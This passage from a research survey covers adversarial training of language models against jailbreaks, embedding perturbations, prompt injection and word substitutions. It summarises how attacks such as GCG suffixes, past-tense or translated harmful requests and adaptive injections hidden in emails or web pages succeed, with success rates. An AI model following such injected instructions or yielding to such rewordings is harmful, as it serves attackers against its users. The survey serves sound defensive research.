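Fu and Wang also tried to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. Like the theory of short training suffixes, their theory is about a one-layer linear transformer, whose attention omits the softmax that normalises attention weights in real models. The transformer answers a regression problem using N solved examples in its prompt. Each input x is a vector of real numbers, and its answer is w · x, where w differs from prompt to prompt.

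An embedding matrix W maps each input to a vector with at most as many coordinates. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead moves the inputs of the last M solved examples by up to ρ each, before W maps them. The error in the test is then at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given W, a larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Training against larger perturbations of the embeddings therefore gives a better guarantee against perturbations of the inputs.

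Their formula for the trained model's prediction suggests where the protection comes from. Suppose each input is a single number with variance one, N is very large, and W multiplies the input by a. The model then predicts

a² / (a² + ε²) · w x

instead of w x. With a = 1, it predicts the full answer when ε = 0, half of it when ε = 1 and a tenth when ε = 3. The model becomes harder to mislead partly because it relies less on the examples, and this also makes it less accurate.

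Enlarging the embeddings can undo the protection. With ε = 3, raising a from 1 to 3 restores the prediction to half the correct answer, but it also raises the fraction that multiplies the attack term in the bound from 1/82 to 1/2. This rescaling problem arises whenever a model can change the units in which the attacker's budget is measured.

A language model's embedding layer is also a linear map, from one-hot vectors to embeddings, and this is the main link between the theory and real models. However, the theorem limits the input attacker to an L2 ball as well, whereas someone attacking text has to jump from one token to another and can also add new tokens. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a particular initialisation, and it replaces the training loss with an upper bound. The final O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows. Showing that small radii leave a model vulnerable would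 require a lower bound on the error.

Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT, because the bound is worse when some of these values are very large or very small. With the penalty, the share of preferred answers on Vicuna rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate fell by one percentage point, but the share of preferred answers fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty may not have caused these differences, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models they tried.

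### Adding prompts from outside the ball

*MixAT* (2025), by Dékány and colleagues, combines discrete attacks on the prompt, including paraphrases, with continuous perturbations of its embeddings in training. They argue that training on either kind alone generalises less well because it covers less of what an attacker can do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, four kinds of attack succeeded on average 1.25% of the time against Zephyr trained with MixAT, compared with 5% and 7.5% for the two CAT versions. On Llama-3-8B, the averages were 3.1% for MixAT and 6.3% for CAT. These gains suggest that training on embedding balls does not completely replace training on written attacks.

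*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a different gap. Adversarially trained models still answer some harmful requests when a user puts them in the past tense or translates them into another language. This changes the wording throughout, so the new request is neither a small movement of the original embeddings nor the original request with a suffix. Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. Training may miss the worst perturbation near a prompt, or it may lack prompts that resemble the ones people will write. A more thorough search for perturbations around the same prompts reduces only the first error.

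To reduce the second, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including before an answer. For each harmful answer, they give it the start of the answer and have it generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. They keep the 16 prompts that work best on the model they are training. They then apply continuous adversarial training to the resulting 1,600 prompts. They report considerably better robustness than CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT. The generated prompts also carried over to other models more often than GCG suffixes did.

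Their theorem concerns how well the generated prompts represent real ones. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the two prompt distributions differ by at most η in total variation (averaged over harmful answers), then the average worst-case losses on them differ by at most 2Mη. Nobody can measure η for all the harmful prompts people might write. The bound also doesn't directly apply to the training data, because keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution. Both losses in the theorem use the same perturbation set, so it doesn't establish whether robustness transfers from one set to another.

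In these experiments, the radius was infinite and only the number of gradient steps limited the attack. So the perturbation set formally contains every text with the same number of tokens, including harmless ones, but a short search explores only part of it. The search, rather than the radius, therefore determines what the model learns to resist.

### A test on prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit in *SecPO* from continuous training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions.

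One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on injections made from fixed text templates and compared this with six continuous versions. The continuous versions added ten embedding vectors to each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Five or ten gradient steps then adjusted these vectors to make the model more likely to follow the injection.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
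|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors in random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors in random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six versions did worse than training on fixed text. Taking ten steps instead of five improved security in every position but reduced general ability, in one case severely.

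The attacks in this test also came from fixed templates, which probably favoured the model trained on fixed text. That model's 1.8% is a misleading measure of its security, because attackers succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time when Chen and colleagues let them adapt their injections to it. The paper doesn't report the same adaptive tests for the six continuous versions, so they could be more or less secure than the fixed-text model against adaptive attacks. The perturbation set also differed from the one Xhonneux and colleagues used, because it inserted new vectors instead of moving existing ones within small balls.

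Training on adaptive text attacks worked much better. At each training step, one language model proposed injections, the model in training responded, and another model scored how far the response had followed the injections. After 240 attempts, the best injection went into the training data. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, so text attacks are now practical in a training loop for a model of this size.

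Chen and colleagues also replaced the usual preference loss, DPO, with SecPO. DPO keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected text, which easily misleads the original model. SecPO instead uses the original model's behaviour on the same text without the injection. The table gives success rates for three adaptive attacks that differ from the one used in training.

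| Training | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive text, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Adaptive text, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

With the same kind of training attack, the new loss lowered each success rate by more than half, so robustness depends on the loss as well as the perturbation set. GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time against the final model, although training had used readable injections. Average performance on ordinary tasks barely changed.

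This is strong evidence that robustness carries over from one search method to another. It is weaker evidence that robustness carries over between perturbation sets. All these attacks insert text into material that the model should not obey, so they search for different members of largely the same set.

### Word substitutions and more specialised neurons

An older comparison with text classifiers gave a less favourable result for embedding balls. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT on two sets of film reviews, MR (short texts) and IMDB (longer ones). They attacked each version with four kinds of word substitution. The table gives the average success of the attacks and the accuracy on unaltered reviews.

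| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Word substitutions (three methods) | 56.1–57.2% | 49.2–59.5% | 83.6–84.6% | 92.6–92.7% |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Embedding ball, PGD | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Embedding ball, smoothness penalty | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% |

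Training on word substitutions made the models more robust than training in embedding balls, but it slightly lowered their accuracy. PGD training in embedding balls raised accuracy on both datasets and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which the models had not seen in training. But on IMDB, attacks succeeded more often against both models trained in embedding balls than against the ordinary model. Back-translation, which translates reviews into another language and back without using an adversary, was the best defence on IMDB.

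The embedding perturbations had a maximum L2 norm of 0.003, at least 50 times smaller than the radii that worked best for Zhu and colleagues on RoBERTa-large. The two models' embeddings may differ in scale, but the comparison suggests that larger perturbations might have given more protection. The small size may also help explain why this result differs from those on chat models. The difference in task may contribute too, since a model does not need to keep track of sentiment to refuse a request.

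The effect of PGD training also differed between attacks, which the averages don't show. On MR, compared with ordinary training, it lowered the success rate of A2T, a substitution attack, from 33.8% to 20.9%, but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%. A2T uses gradients at the embeddings to choose which words to replace, while TextFooler tests the effect of removing each word. PGD training may therefore have made the gradients less useful to A2T without making the model more robust to substitutions, which would be a form of gradient masking.

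Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to more specialised neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, with ordinary training and with the two embedding-space methods. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most strongly associated with it, listed the words that activated these neurons most, and counted how many belonged to that part of speech. Across the eight categories in their table, 33 of 71 words belonged to the right part of speech for the ordinary model, 40 of 76 with the smoothness penalty and 48 of 73 with PGD.

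The results differ widely between categories. With PGD training, matches for third-person verbs such as "believes" rose from 4 of 10 to 9 of 10, but matches for past-tense verbs fell from 5 of 5 to none. In a further test, a linear model predicting the label from only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 34.2% with the ordinary model, 38.6% with the smoothness penalty and 35.3% with PGD. PGD had the most specialised neurons in the word lists, but it gained only about one percentage point over the ordinary model in this test.

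This is one of the few measurements of how adversarial training changes individual neurons in a language model. It does not compare perturbation sets, because it includes no model trained on word substitutions. The neurons also come from models that label parts of speech, while the robustness tests used models that classify reviews.

### What transfer can show about features

A model's output score is a feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition because it assigns a number to every input. This makes a failure of transfer more informative than a success. If a model withstands one perturbation set but fails under another, its score is a learned feature that is robust under the first set and non-robust under the second, provided that the attack used for the first set was strong enough to find any failures. If the model withstands both, only the score has been tested, and the features used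 to compute it may not be robust.

Suppose a chat model has three detectors of harmful requests and refuses when at least two respond. A suffix can switch off only the first detector, and a perturbation of the embeddings can switch off only the second. The model refuses under either attack alone, although only the third detector is robust to both. A model that uses only the third detector would also refuse under either attack, but someone studying its circuits would find a different mechanism.

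A model that refuses every request withstands every attack that tries to prevent a refusal. Its decision to refuse is not a useful feature, because it never varies and so cannot correlate with whether a request is harmful. Tests of whether robustness transfers therefore also need to measure helpfulness and include harmless requests worded like the harmful ones.

Some evidence already suggests that training against different sets can produce different internal structures. Abbas and colleagues found that refusal was concentrated in fewer directions in Llama 2 after latent training than after embedding-space training. Elimadi measured features and circuits in GPT-2 but did not attack the models with altered text. The studies of transfer to written attacks on chat models measured behaviour but not features.

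One experiment could measure both whether robustness carries over between perturbation sets and whether the sets lead a model to the same features. Researchers would train copies of one model, each against a different set: word substitutions, adversarial suffixes, norm-bounded changes to the embeddings, or norm-bounded changes to the hidden activations. They would train another copy on the same data without perturbations. They would then attack every copy with every set and train a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of all the copies. If copies that withstand the same attacks also use the same autoencoder features, and switching those features off removes the robustness, the different perturbation sets have probably led the model to the same features.
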